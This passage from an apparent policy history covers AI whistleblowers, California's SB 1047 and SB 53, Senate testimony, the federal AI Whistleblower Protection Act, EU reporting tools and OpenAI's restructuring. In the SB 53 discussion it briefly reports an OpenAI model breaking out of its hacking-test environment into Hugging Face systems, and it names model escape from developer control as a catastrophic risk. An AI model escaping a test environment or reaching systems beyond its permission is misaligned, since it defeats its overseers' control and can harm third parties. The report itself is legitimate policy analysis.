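OpenAI came out against the bill in August, saying that it would slow innovation and that the federal government should regulate advanced AI because of its importance to national security. DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI's opposition to AI safety bill* reported that OpenAI's letter also quoted a warning from Representative Zoe Lofgren that companies might incorporate elsewhere or withhold models from California. Google and Meta opposed the bill too. Meta, which let anyone download its models, objected that developers could become liable for what other people did with them.

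Anthropic asked for changes, and Wiener accepted several. The August amendments dropped a proposed state agency for advanced models and stopped the attorney general from suing over poor safety practices before any harm or imminent threat. They also replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take "reasonable care". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but he did not fully endorse it.

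On 22 August, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, former OpenAI employees who had both signed the right to warn letter, answered OpenAI's objections to SB 1047 one by one in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024). They called the proposed federal laws inadequate and said Congress had shown no willingness to pass meaningful ones. They answered the threat of an exodus from California by noting that OpenAI had threatened to leave Europe over the EU's AI Act and then stayed. They added that Altman had asked the Senate for regulation the year before.

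The pair's best argument was that the bill mostly turned promises OpenAI had already made, to the White House and at a summit in Seoul, into legal duties. OpenAI could fairly reply that a legal duty is riskier than a promise, because a court may interpret it in ways the company did not expect, but it would then be conceding that its promises were weaker than they had sounded. According to a TechCrunch report, reposted on techcom.pages.dev as *Disappointed but not surprised*, OpenAI instead responded that the pair had mischaracterised its position and that it had endorsed several AI bills in Congress.

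A larger group followed on 9 September. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported that about 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed a statement supporting SB 1047. They wrote that the most powerful models might soon make biological weapons easier to obtain, and that it was "feasible and appropriate" for the labs to test for such dangers and take reasonable precautions.

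Many of the signatories were not defying their employers. Jan Leike and Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder, worked at Anthropic, which thought the bill was probably worth having, and xAI's head of legal worked for Elon Musk, who had publicly backed it. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* counted 113 names and cited The San Francisco Standard's finding that 37 were current employees of companies opposing the bill, including 19 at Google DeepMind. The 37 took a real risk with their careers, but they were a tiny fraction of their companies' staff and did not threaten to leave. Google could ignore its signatories far more easily than OpenAI's board could ignore almost its whole staff in 2023.

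### The September hearing

The witnesses at the Senate's AI hearings in 2023 had been executives and professors. On 17 September 2024, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley's subcommittee heard from Saunders; Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member; Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google; and David Evan Harris, who had worked on election interference and responsible AI at Facebook and its parent company, Meta. Hawley said executives always seemed to have "a very significant financial interest" in their rosy predictions, and that these witnesses had less of one.

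The most specific allegation came from Saunders (2024), who said in *Written Testimony* that for long periods OpenAI had vulnerabilities that would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass access controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. He gave no dates and produced no documents, so the senators could not check the claim, but he was under oath and describing systems he had used himself.

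Saunders also thought that AI able to do most economically valuable work could arrive in as little as three years. As evidence, he said OpenAI's new model, o1, had gone from failing to qualify for an international computer science competition to winning a gold medal. This overstated the result. OpenAI itself reported that o1 reached the gold standard only when allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, and that it ranked around the middle of the field under the contest's limit of 50. An OpenAI system did reach gold under the normal limits the following year. Near the end of the hearing, Saunders estimated at least a 10% chance of something "catastrophically dangerous" within about three years, a personal judgement for which he offered no calculation.

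Saunders and Toner both described labs that chose a launch date first and then fitted in as much safety work as the time allowed. Toner (2024) wrote in *Written testimony* that serving on OpenAI's board had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". When Blumenthal asked for examples, she cited two that the press had already reported. One was Microsoft's unapproved test in India, which Kokotajlo had also described. She said it had given GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users. The other was OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o the day before a Google event, while staff worried that the company could not fully carry out its safety commitments. She was still bound by confidentiality, so the senators learned few new facts from her.

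Toner was also careful not to overclaim. Hawley read out Altman's 2023 statement that OpenAI tested its models extensively before release, and asked if it was accurate. Toner answered that the company could accurately be described that way, and that the important questions were how much testing was enough and who decided (Hendrix, 2024, *Transcript*). Asked if OpenAI was doing enough, she said it depended on how fast the technology advanced.

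Mitchell and Harris explained why the problem was not limited to OpenAI. In *Written Testimony*, Mitchell (2024) said that Google's promotions and raises rewarded staff for launching things, and that nobody wins promotion "for the bad headlines that never exist". She and her colleagues had responded by inventing model cards, which they could launch. These documents record a model's intended uses and how well it works for different groups of people. Harris recalled an acquaintance at Facebook who avoided safety teams because their best result was that nothing happened. He said both teams he had worked on had since disappeared.

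The witnesses disagreed about how seriously to take human-level AI, and Mitchell said she did not know what the term meant. But their proposals overlapped considerably. Saunders wanted testing by outsiders before and after release, an independent oversight body, and a clear point of contact in government for worried employees. Toner asked for transparency rules, research on measuring AI, outside audits, more technical staff in government, clearer liability and better whistleblower protection. Mitchell wanted research grants and compulsory documentation, some of it open only to vetted auditors. She called existing whistleblower protections "virtually meaningless", because an employer who can dismiss staff at will can easily give another reason for firing them. Harris asked for licences, liability and labels on AI-generated content, with no exemption for models that anyone can download.

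Toner also challenged the argument that regulation would let China take the lead in AI. She said China already regulated its own AI companies heavily, faced economic trouble and American controls on chips, and was far from being able to overtake the United States.

Seven senators took part, and several spent their time on subjects where they already had bills, such as election deepfakes, payment for journalists and online privacy. John Kennedy of Louisiana told the witnesses that the American people did not understand them, and that often he did not either. But Blumenthal got Saunders and Toner to explain the gap in whistleblower law, then restated it for the record.

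Blumenthal also promised the text of his and Hawley's licensing bill "very, very shortly". That Congress ended in January 2025 without passing a licensing bill. In September 2025 the two senators introduced a different bill, which would require developers to submit advanced models to the Energy Department for testing.

### The case against the bill and the veto

Some of the opposition came from people outside the AI labs. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor and one of the best-known researchers in the field, opposed the bill, LAist reported. So did more than 130 start-up founders, who wrote that its "vague language" could "kill California tech". Few start-ups could afford to train a model that SB 1047 covered, but many built their products on large models that other companies released for free. The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, argued that the bill would limit start-ups' access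 to such models and leave them more dependent on proprietary ones. This was probably the strongest objection, because a company that publishes a model cannot recall the copies or supervise their use, so a cautious legal department might advise against publishing. The bill partly addressed this objection by requiring a developer to be able to shut down only the copies it controlled.

Business groups attacked the burden on developers. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Request for Veto* (2024) objected to "unrealistic guarantees" and to liability "regardless of culpability". Those complaints fitted the early drafts better than the final text, which required developers to take reasonable care, an ordinary standard in American law that does not demand guarantees. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) called the bill premature and said it would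 duplicate federal efforts. Different rules in fifty states would be costly, but the federal efforts of the time were mostly voluntary or rested on Biden's short-lived executive order.

Newsom gave a different reason in the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024). He wrote that by covering only the largest and most expensive models, the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. Industry had mostly complained that the bill regulated too much, but Newsom's argument implied that it covered too little. His argument looked stronger after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled o1 in mathematics and programming. The company put the cost of the main training run behind R1 at under $6 million.

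He also objected, as The Decoder reported, that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model, regardless of whether the system worked in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions. Regulating by use is sensible for software that approves loans or reads X-rays. It works less well for the dangers SB 1047 addressed, because someone seeking help with a biological weapon could ask an ordinary chatbot at home.

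Newsom agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a major incident before acting, according to Courthouse News. It is hard to know how far his published reasons for the veto were his real ones. On the day of the Senate hearing, he told a technology conference that he worried about the bill's chilling effect, especially on open-source developers. Nancy Pelosi and other prominent California Democrats had also urged him to reject it. Overriding the veto required two-thirds of each chamber, and the bill had passed the Assembly with 48 votes, six short.

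### Whether staff support changed anything

The employees' statement came too late to affect the bill's text. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) dates the last amendment to 22 August, and the statement appeared on the day the bill reached Newsom. It could then influence only his decision, and he vetoed the bill.

Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote six days before the legislature's final votes, early enough to sway legislators, but there is no sign that they did. The state Senate had approved the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May, before the right to warn letter appeared. Its final vote, on 29 August, was 30 to 9, according to the encyclopaedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Opposition therefore grew during the summer, when insiders were most outspoken, though it might have grown more without them.

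Insiders influenced how legislators described the problem. In June the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave its members an analysis of the bill before their hearing. The committee's analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), opened with a long quotation from the right to warn letter. The bill appears to have already contained whistleblower protection, so the letter may have helped to keep or widen the clause but did not create it. SB 53, the successor that Newsom signed in 2025, included similar protection.

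Most of the changes to SB 1047 that can be traced to anyone in the industry came from Anthropic. Wiener needed at least one leading lab to say it could accept his bill, and Anthropic could offer that in return for amendments. The employees supported the bill as it stood, which gave him no reason to change it.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner and the race with China

In their August letter, Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote that OpenAI had fired a colleague "in part for raising concerns about security practices". They meant Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on the superalignment team. He shared Saunders's fear that someone would steal OpenAI's models but drew a very different conclusion about what the government should do.

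Aschenbrenner gave his account of the dismissal to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024. He said he had written an internal memo warning that OpenAI's security could not stop foreign spies from stealing its models and methods. After a serious security incident, he shared the memo with some of the directors, and the company gave him a formal warning. It dismissed him in April 2024 for leaking. He said the supposed leak was a document about preparing for advanced AI, which he had stripped of sensitive information and sent to three outside researchers for comment, as colleagues often did. He said OpenAI told him that the memo was a major reason it dismissed him instead of warning him again.

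OpenAI told The New York Times that Aschenbrenner's security concerns had not led to his departure, and that it disagreed with his description of its security. Saunders and Kokotajlo's letter adds little support for his account, because its source for the claim was an interview with him. He admits sharing the document, so the dispute is about whether OpenAI would have dismissed a less troublesome employee for doing the same. Only OpenAI's internal records could settle that. SB 1047 would not have protected him for sending a document to outside researchers, because its whistleblower clause covered only disclosures to officials.

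That June Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, an essay of about 165 pages that extrapolated two trends. The computing power used to train the best models was growing about threefold a year, and better methods were making training about three times as efficient each year. Together they gave a gain of about tenfold a year, or 10,000-fold over four years. He reasoned that a gain of that size had led from GPT-2 to the far more capable GPT-4, so another might produce a system able to do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. Millions of copies could then speed up AI research and lead quickly to superintelligence, AI that is better than the best humans at nearly everything. The weakest part of the argument is the step from computing power to ability, because nobody had shown that another 10,000-fold gain would produce a researcher and not just a much better chatbot.

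Aschenbrenner concluded that whichever country reached superintelligence first would gain a decisive military advantage. He wanted the labs to guard their secrets far more tightly and America to build its data centres at home or in allied democracies. He expected the government to take charge of the work by 2027 or 2028, in something like a new Manhattan Project. He took seriously the danger of losing control of AI, and argued that a comfortable lead over China would let America slow down at the riskiest moment.

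The essay found readers close to the incoming administration, including Ivanka Trump, who recommended it publicly in September 2024. The top recommendation that November from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to human-level AI. The proposal closely resembled Aschenbrenner's, but the commission already focused on risks from China and might have reached it without him. Politicians could also support his ideas more easily than Saunders's, because they could back more power stations, tighter security and a race with China without voting to restrain an American company. Aschenbrenner later started an investment fund that bet on AI's growth, which gave him a financial interest in people believing his forecast.

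Toner and Aschenbrenner both thought that America was ahead of China. Toner thought the lead was large enough for Congress to regulate AI, but Aschenbrenner thought that China could erase it with a single theft and that only a faster, more secretive national effort would preserve it. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang objected in *Superintelligence Strategy* that such an effort would be dangerous, because China would notice it and might sabotage the data centres before America could finish.

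## 2025 and 2026: whistleblower laws and the labs' own reporting channels

Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The new law lets developers decide how much risk is acceptable but requires them to publish their safety plans, follow them and tell the truth about them. It also protects some employees who report a danger, even if no law has been broken.

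### Who and what SB 53 covers

The law applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year are "large" frontier developers and have extra duties. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers in January 2026, and only OpenAI as a large one. Labs seldom publish how much computing they use, so there may have been others.

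The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives its fullest protection to a "covered employee", someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include theft of a model's weights that leads to harm, and loss of control of a model that injures or kills someone. A covered employee can report a breach of SB 53's transparency rules. They can also report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law.

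A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only cases where the model does this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by escaping the control of its developer or user, or by committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human supervision.

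The employee may take the report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem.

### Three employees with the same concern

Suppose tests at a large frontier developer show that a new model can give expert help in making a pathogen that could kill thousands of people. Managers plan to release the model with a filter that their staff found easy to evade, and three employees decide to act.

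A risk assessor who ran the tests reports the results to the attorney general. The law covers both her job and this kind of danger, so the company may not punish her or enforce a contract that forbids the report. If it dismisses her anyway, she can sue, and she has to show only that her report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her for legitimate, independent reasons. This demanding standard partly addresses Margaret Mitchell's complaint to the Senate that an employer can easily give another reason for a firing. The assessor can also ask for a temporary court order protecting her during the case. The judge must consider whether her treatment would frighten her colleagues into silence, and an appeal does not suspend the order. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her lawyers.

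A training engineer sends the same report to the attorney general. He keeps the computing cluster running and learned of the results from a colleague, so it is unclear whether he is a covered employee. The Institute for Law & AI thinks the definition probably includes most people whose work relates to safety, and might include anyone responsible for information security. But a court could limit it to the few specialists who deal with catastrophic risks.

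If the court took the narrow view, the engineer would have to rely on section 1102.5, the general statute, which protects any employee who reports a violation of law. A letter warning only that the model could kill thousands would not qualify. The statute would protect him if he reported, with reasonable cause to believe it, that the company had published a misleading account of the tests or ignored its own safety framework, because SB 53 makes both illegal. His job could therefore depend on how he words the letter, and he would probably need a lawyer's help to write it.

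The third employee, a researcher, posts the results on social media because the release is days away. Even if the danger is imminent, SB 53 does not protect her, because the public is not among the recipients it lists. The company could dismiss her and might sue her for disclosing confidential information. If she had also written to the attorney general, the law would forbid the company from punishing her for the letter, but the company could say it was punishing her for the post. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, and it became a practical question whom the law covers.

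### How much the California law changed

An employee would now have more protection in Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical case, in which a lab releases a model capable of devastating cyberattacks and misrepresents the test results. A covered employee could report the danger itself if the model could carry out an attack with no meaningful human supervision, but an attack directed by a human hacker would fall outside the definition of catastrophic risk, whatever its scale. However, a frontier developer may no longer make a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, and a large one also may not make such a statement about whether it follows its safety framework. Section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports either kind of false statement to a government agency.

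The high threshold also causes difficulties. As the Institute for Law & AI points out, an employee who expects 49 deaths does not have a catastrophic risk to report, and neither does one who expects hundreds of deaths in separate incidents. Few researchers could estimate the harm that precisely. Sayidali and colleagues describe an OpenAI model that broke out of the environment where the company was testing its hacking skills and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. To report this as a catastrophic risk, a covered employee who had foreseen it would have needed reasonable cause to think that it threatened more than 50 people or $1 billion of property.

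Contractors have no protection under either California statute, although labs often hire them to look for dangerous behaviour in models. In December 2025, Winshell reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed who qualifies. "Illusion" fairly describes what contractors get, but it is too strong for the risk assessor, who has a good claim in court, and for anyone who catches a large developer lying about its safety framework.

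The deterrent is also weak. The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating against a whistleblower, and a company with $500 million in annual revenue earns that in about ten minutes. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million for other breaches, such as failing to publish a safety framework. A lawsuit by the employee is probably a greater threat to the company than the fine, but the employee has to be willing to sue.

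It is also unclear what a report would achieve. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law. The office may pass a report to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, taking account of trade secrets and security, but the public cannot obtain the report under the state's records law. Outsiders have no official count of how often employees have used the law, but from 1 January 2027 the attorney general must publish aggregated, anonymised information each year about the reports the office has reviewed.

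### The anonymous channel

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to give covered employees a "reasonable internal process" for reporting anonymously. The developer must update the person who made the report each month on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. The quarterly rule matters most because it means a manager cannot lawfully keep a serious warning from the board indefinitely.

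The word "reasonable" leaves the company a lot of freedom. It could put its own lawyers, whose duty is to the company, not the employee, in charge of the channel. It does not have to publish how many reports arrive or have an outsider audit the channel. Nothing explicitly stops it from trying to identify who wrote an anonymous report, and if only five people knew about a failed test, it could probably guess which of them reported it.

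An employee may use the channel to submit a report in good faith, but SB 53 forbids retaliation only if they had "reasonable cause" to believe what they reported. An honest employee with weak evidence can therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company identifies and dismisses them.

### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

In May 2025 Chuck Grassley and five other U.S. senators from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which would cover far more people. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors of any company, regardless of its computing power or revenue. They could report a violation of federal law connected with AI, or a failure to "appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. They could also report a security lapse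 that might let someone steal an advanced AI system. They could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, any member of Congress or a manager.

This bill would give the risk assessor and the training engineer the same rights, because its protections don't depend on a person's job. It would still give no rights to the researcher who posted on social media.

An employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor, and could take the case to a federal jury if the department did not decide it within 180 days. An employee who won would get the job back, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation, including legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or send the dispute to private arbitration first.

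The main weakness is the phrase "failure to appropriately respond". *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) calls for removing it. In the pathogen case, the company could argue that its filter was an appropriate response. The employee would then have to prove that the danger existed and that the filter was inadequate, which is the point she and her managers disagreed about. The law for federal employees has protected reports of "substantial and specific" dangers for decades without this condition.

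The bill also does not cover reports about violations of state law. An engineer who told California's attorney general only that a lab had broken SB 53 would have no federal protection, even though states have been passing AI laws faster than Congress. The bill also leaves out researchers at outside organisations that test models for a lab. The lab does not employ them but can cut off their access if it dislikes what they find. Gitau and colleagues, who campaign for stronger protection, would extend the bill to anyone with access to a private system under a written agreement and add fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue for each violation. A company could reasonably object that such a fine might be far out of proportion to the harm done to one employee.

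Equity is the most expensive uncertainty for an individual whistleblower. The bill does not specify whether lost pay includes it. Suppose a lab dismisses an engineer who earns $557,000 a year, the median that Ganz and Koch reported for Anthropic, and she wins her case after a year without work. Her award of double lost pay would be about $1.1 million before interest if equity is included, and between about $480,000 and $620,000 if only cash is. The bill also does not specify whether cancelling vested shares counts as retaliation, though Sayidali and colleagues think one additional sentence could resolve this.

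They also want Congress to forbid companies from writing contracts that silence whistleblowers, as the SEC's rule does. SB 53 already prohibits frontier developers from entering into or enforcing contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected reports. But neither measure would have banned OpenAI's 2024 nondisparagement clause outright, because a lab could still forbid public criticism if it made an exception for reports to managers and officials.

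### The bill's progress in Congress

Grassley chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, but his bill went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, whose chair, Bill Cassidy, controls whether it advances. Grassley's office announced in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that 22 groups had written to Cassidy in support. MeriTalk reported that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, the Democrat who had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, would lead the companion bill in the House. As of June 2026, LegisLetter's *S. 1792* (2026) showed no action on the Senate bill since its referral in May 2025.

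In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democratic co-sponsor, tried to bypass the committee by offering nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence authorisation bill. The amendment would still have to stay in the bill through negotiations over the final text, and the sponsors have only until this Congress ends in January 2027 to pass the protections.

Obernolte made a second proposal that June, when he and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which combines whistleblower protection with transparency rules for the most advanced models. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it would also restrict state laws for three years through preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts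 it. Employees could therefore gain federal rights and lose some of their Californian ones in the same vote, and whether that left them better off would depend on the final wording.

### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, regulates how the largest developers manage severe risks. Employees of these developers who report a danger rely mainly on the state's general whistleblower law, section 740 of its Labor Law. This protects employees and individual contractors in every industry who tell a supervisor or a public body about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, but it does not protect the researcher's post. It sets no minimum number of deaths, so a risk to one person can be enough. The training engineer would therefore have a stronger claim in New York than in California. Employees must normally try in good faith to tell the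 employer before going to a public body, unless the danger is imminent and serious.

European Union law comes closest to protecting a public post. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive covers people who go public if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or if the authorities have not acted on an earlier report in time. It also covers contractors, shareholders and relatives who might suffer retaliation. Covering relatives could matter in a small industry where couples often work for the same lab or for rival ones. But the directive only protects reports of breaches of EU law. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so releasing a dangerous model without adequate precautions may be such a breach.

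In November 2025 the European AI Office, which enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, opened an online reporting channel for people with a professional connection to a developer. Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, lists employees, contractors, shareholders and managers among them. They can write in any official EU language, attach documents and stay anonymous. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* explains that a secure inbox lets officials ask follow-up questions without learning who the person is. Without a way to ask for missing details, investigators often cannot pursue anonymous tips.

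The tool opened about eight months before the directive's protection against retaliation extended to reports about the AI Act. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025) gave 2 August 2026 as the date this protection would start. An engineer in San Francisco could probably use the tool to report on a model sold in Europe, but she would be unwise to rely on European law to protect her if a Californian employer then dismissed her.

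### What legislators took from the 2024 disclosures

Senator Chuck Grassley's bill is the one most clearly connected to the people who spoke out in 2024. The background section of his office's announcement cited his 2024 letter to Sam Altman about OpenAI's restrictive agreements, and his office has since given such agreements as a reason for the bill. The bill's ban on waiving rights by contract directly addresses that complaint, and its ban on compulsory arbitration would override a term that was in OpenAI's exit papers.

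The provision on security lapses addresses a problem like the one William Saunders described when he testified that hundreds of OpenAI engineers could have stolen its best models. Josh Hawley heard that testimony in September 2024 and co-sponsored the bill eight months later. But the bill's text does not credit Saunders, and senators worried about China had their own reasons to want reports of security lapses.

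SB 53's findings credit the governor's expert report on AI policy and testimony at legislative hearings, and mention neither the exit contracts nor the right to warn letter. The letter probably influenced California law mainly through the debate on SB 1047. SB 53 comes closest to the one of the letter's four principles that would let employees raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. But it guarantees anonymous reporting only inside the company, and gives the independent body no role. No American legislator has adopted the letter's principle that employees should be free to share confidential information publicly once other processes have failed.

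### The labs' own policies

Before SB 53, each lab decided how its staff could raise safety concerns. OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in 2024, after the dispute over its exit contracts. Staff can take concerns to a manager, the human resources or legal department, or an anonymous hotline, and OpenAI acknowledges in the policy their right to report to government agencies.

Anthropic included a reporting channel in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it applies as its models become more capable. The October 2024 version let staff anonymously report breaches of the policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy. Anthropic also promised a way to take reports about that officer's own conduct to members of the board. The channel was for breaches of the policy, so it was less suited to an employee who believed the policy itself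 was too weak.

Google DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet, is listed on the stock market, as is Meta. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the audit committee of a listed company's board to have a procedure for anonymous employee complaints about accounting. The law therefore guarantees a DeepMind researcher a way to report false revenue figures to the board, but the Act requires no equivalent for reporting a dangerous model. xAI's risk management framework of August 2025 referred to the protection employees have when they warn government agencies of imminent threats to public safety, which is more a legal right than a company procedure.

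In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which grades labs on their safety practices, found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. The highest overall grade was a C+, for Anthropic. That summer the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit founded by Karl Koch, began a campaign asking the labs to publish their policies and evidence of how well they worked. A published policy lets a job applicant see whether a complaint about the chief executive would go to someone who reports to the chief executive. Figures on how often employees use a hotline would be more informative, because a written policy doesn't show whether they trust it.

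SB 53 settles the question of access to the board for large frontier developers, but leaves open whether outsiders will examine their reporting channels. The developers' safety frameworks must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but those assessments don't have to cover the reporting channels.

### Whether internal reporting works

The best-known evidence in favour of internal channels comes from ordinary companies. For *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), the accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch obtained more than a million internal reports made at American public companies from NAVEX Global, a firm that runs hotlines for employers. After allowing for differences such as company size, they found that a company whose report volume was one standard deviation higher had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the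 next three years and paid 20.4% less in settlements.

Stubben and Welch's explanation for this result is that companies with busy hotlines hear about problems early enough to fix them. Their study cannot rule out the alternative that well-run companies both encourage complaints and give people fewer reasons to sue.

Even if the hotlines did prevent lawsuits, they might do less for safety at an AI lab. Most hotline reports concern familiar problems such as harassment, theft or false expenses, and a manager can discipline the person responsible without changing the company's plans. To act on a report that a model is unsafe, the company may have to delay its most important product while rivals release theirs. The managers who receive the report may already know the facts and have decided to accept the risk, as staff at OpenAI found when warnings there went unheeded in the summer of 2026.

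Lawsuits are also a poor measure of the dangers that worry safety researchers. A lab could ignore every warning about a catastrophic risk for three years and face no lawsuit, because the catastrophe had not happened yet. A more useful measure would be how often a report led a lab to repeat an evaluation, strengthen a safeguard or postpone a release, but SB 53 does not require labs to publish those figures.

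## 2025 to spring 2026: staff take sides in court

Insiders who get no answer from their lab can also take their case to a judge or a state official. In April 2025, former OpenAI employees asked a federal judge and two state attorneys general to preserve the nonprofit's control of the company. In March 2026, employees of OpenAI and Google asked a federal court to protect Anthropic, their competitor, from punishment by the US Department of Defense. Richer and more powerful people were already fighting in both disputes, so it is hard to tell how much difference the staff made.

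### OpenAI's plan to end nonprofit control

OpenAI's nonprofit board used its legal power to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, and investors reportedly disliked the nonprofit's oversight of the business after that. Late in 2024 the company proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit would have received shares but would no longer have overseen the business.

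Elon Musk was already suing OpenAI. He had put $38 million into it in its early years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), and accused Altman and Greg Brockman of turning to moneymaking without telling him. His own lab, xAI, stood to gain if a court held OpenAI back.

On 11 April 2025 twelve former employees asked the judge to consider an amicus brief, a submission from someone outside the case. Lawrence Lessig, who had represented the right to warn signatories, filed the request (Goldman, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*, 2025). The former employees wrote that removing the nonprofit's controlling role "would fundamentally violate its mission" (Bloomberg Law, *Ex-OpenAI Staff Oppose Startup Overhaul in Musk Legal Fight*, 2025). They also argued that the nonprofit's control had helped to attract safety-minded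 researchers, The Decoder reported. Musk had left the board in 2018, so he could not describe from experience what the company had told recruits since then. Any of the twelve who still held OpenAI equity were probably arguing against their own financial interest, since investors wanted the change.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to accept the brief. She was deciding whether Musk had valid legal claims, and wrote that the brief made factual assertions and did not help her with the legal issues.

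Former employees also approached the officials who could block the plan. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware and based in San Francisco, so the attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, had authority over its charity. A coalition called Not For Private Gain (2025) asked them to intervene in a letter of 17 April. Goldman (2025) counted nine former OpenAI employees among more than 30 signatories. The Associated Press counted ten and noted the support of three Nobel laureates.

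The coalition argued that OpenAI's legal purpose was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefited everyone, not to build it, so raising more money to build it did not automatically serve that purpose. Page Hedley, a former policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI, told the Associated Press that he worried about "who owns and controls this technology once it's created".

### The reversal and the October terms

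On 5 May, 18 days after the letter, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. Not For Private Gain (2025) replied that this "might be a step in the right direction" but that the company had given too few details. The coalition had reason to be cautious, because even if a nonprofit appointed a company's directors, the law could still let them trade off the nonprofit's mission against profit.

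On 28 October, Jennings announced in the Delaware Department of Justice's *Delaware secures structural reform and action on safety from global AI leader* (2025) that she would not object to a revised plan. The two states had already obtained 20 concessions, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). The nonprofit took about a quarter of the shares and kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. Those directors must put the mission ahead of shareholders' interests on safety and security.

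Suppose a new model appears dangerous in tests, and delaying it for three months would cost shareholders $2 billion. The directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could weigh that loss against the danger and decide to release the model. OpenAI's directors must put the mission first, though they still judge for themselves how dangerous the model is. The coalition thought the outcome was still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission, but called it "a substantial improvement" on the original proposal.

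Most of the credit belongs to the states, which could have gone to court to stop the restructuring. The Delaware Department of Justice says OpenAI changed its plan after "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta, and OpenAI credited its discussions with them and with civic leaders. Jennings had begun her review in 2024, months before the former employees wrote to her. Dozens of California charities had separately pressed Bonta to protect the nonprofit's assets, and Musk's lawsuit could have undone the plan even if both states accepted it.

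The former employees may have had more influence on the terms than on the reversal. Musk was a competitor and the charities were concerned largely with money, whereas people who had worked at OpenAI could explain why it mattered who controlled the release of a model. Their coalition examined what nonprofit control would mean under ordinary Delaware law in its May letter, and the October terms departed from ordinary law on exactly the decisions that worried the coalition. But the states' lawyers could have spotted this weakness in ordinary law themselves.

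### The subpoenas and the trial

While the states were negotiating, OpenAI's lawyers subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised the company. Nathan Calvin was general counsel of Encode, a small group that had campaigned for SB 53. In October 2025 he wrote that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home to serve a subpoena demanding his private messages with California legislators and former OpenAI employees.

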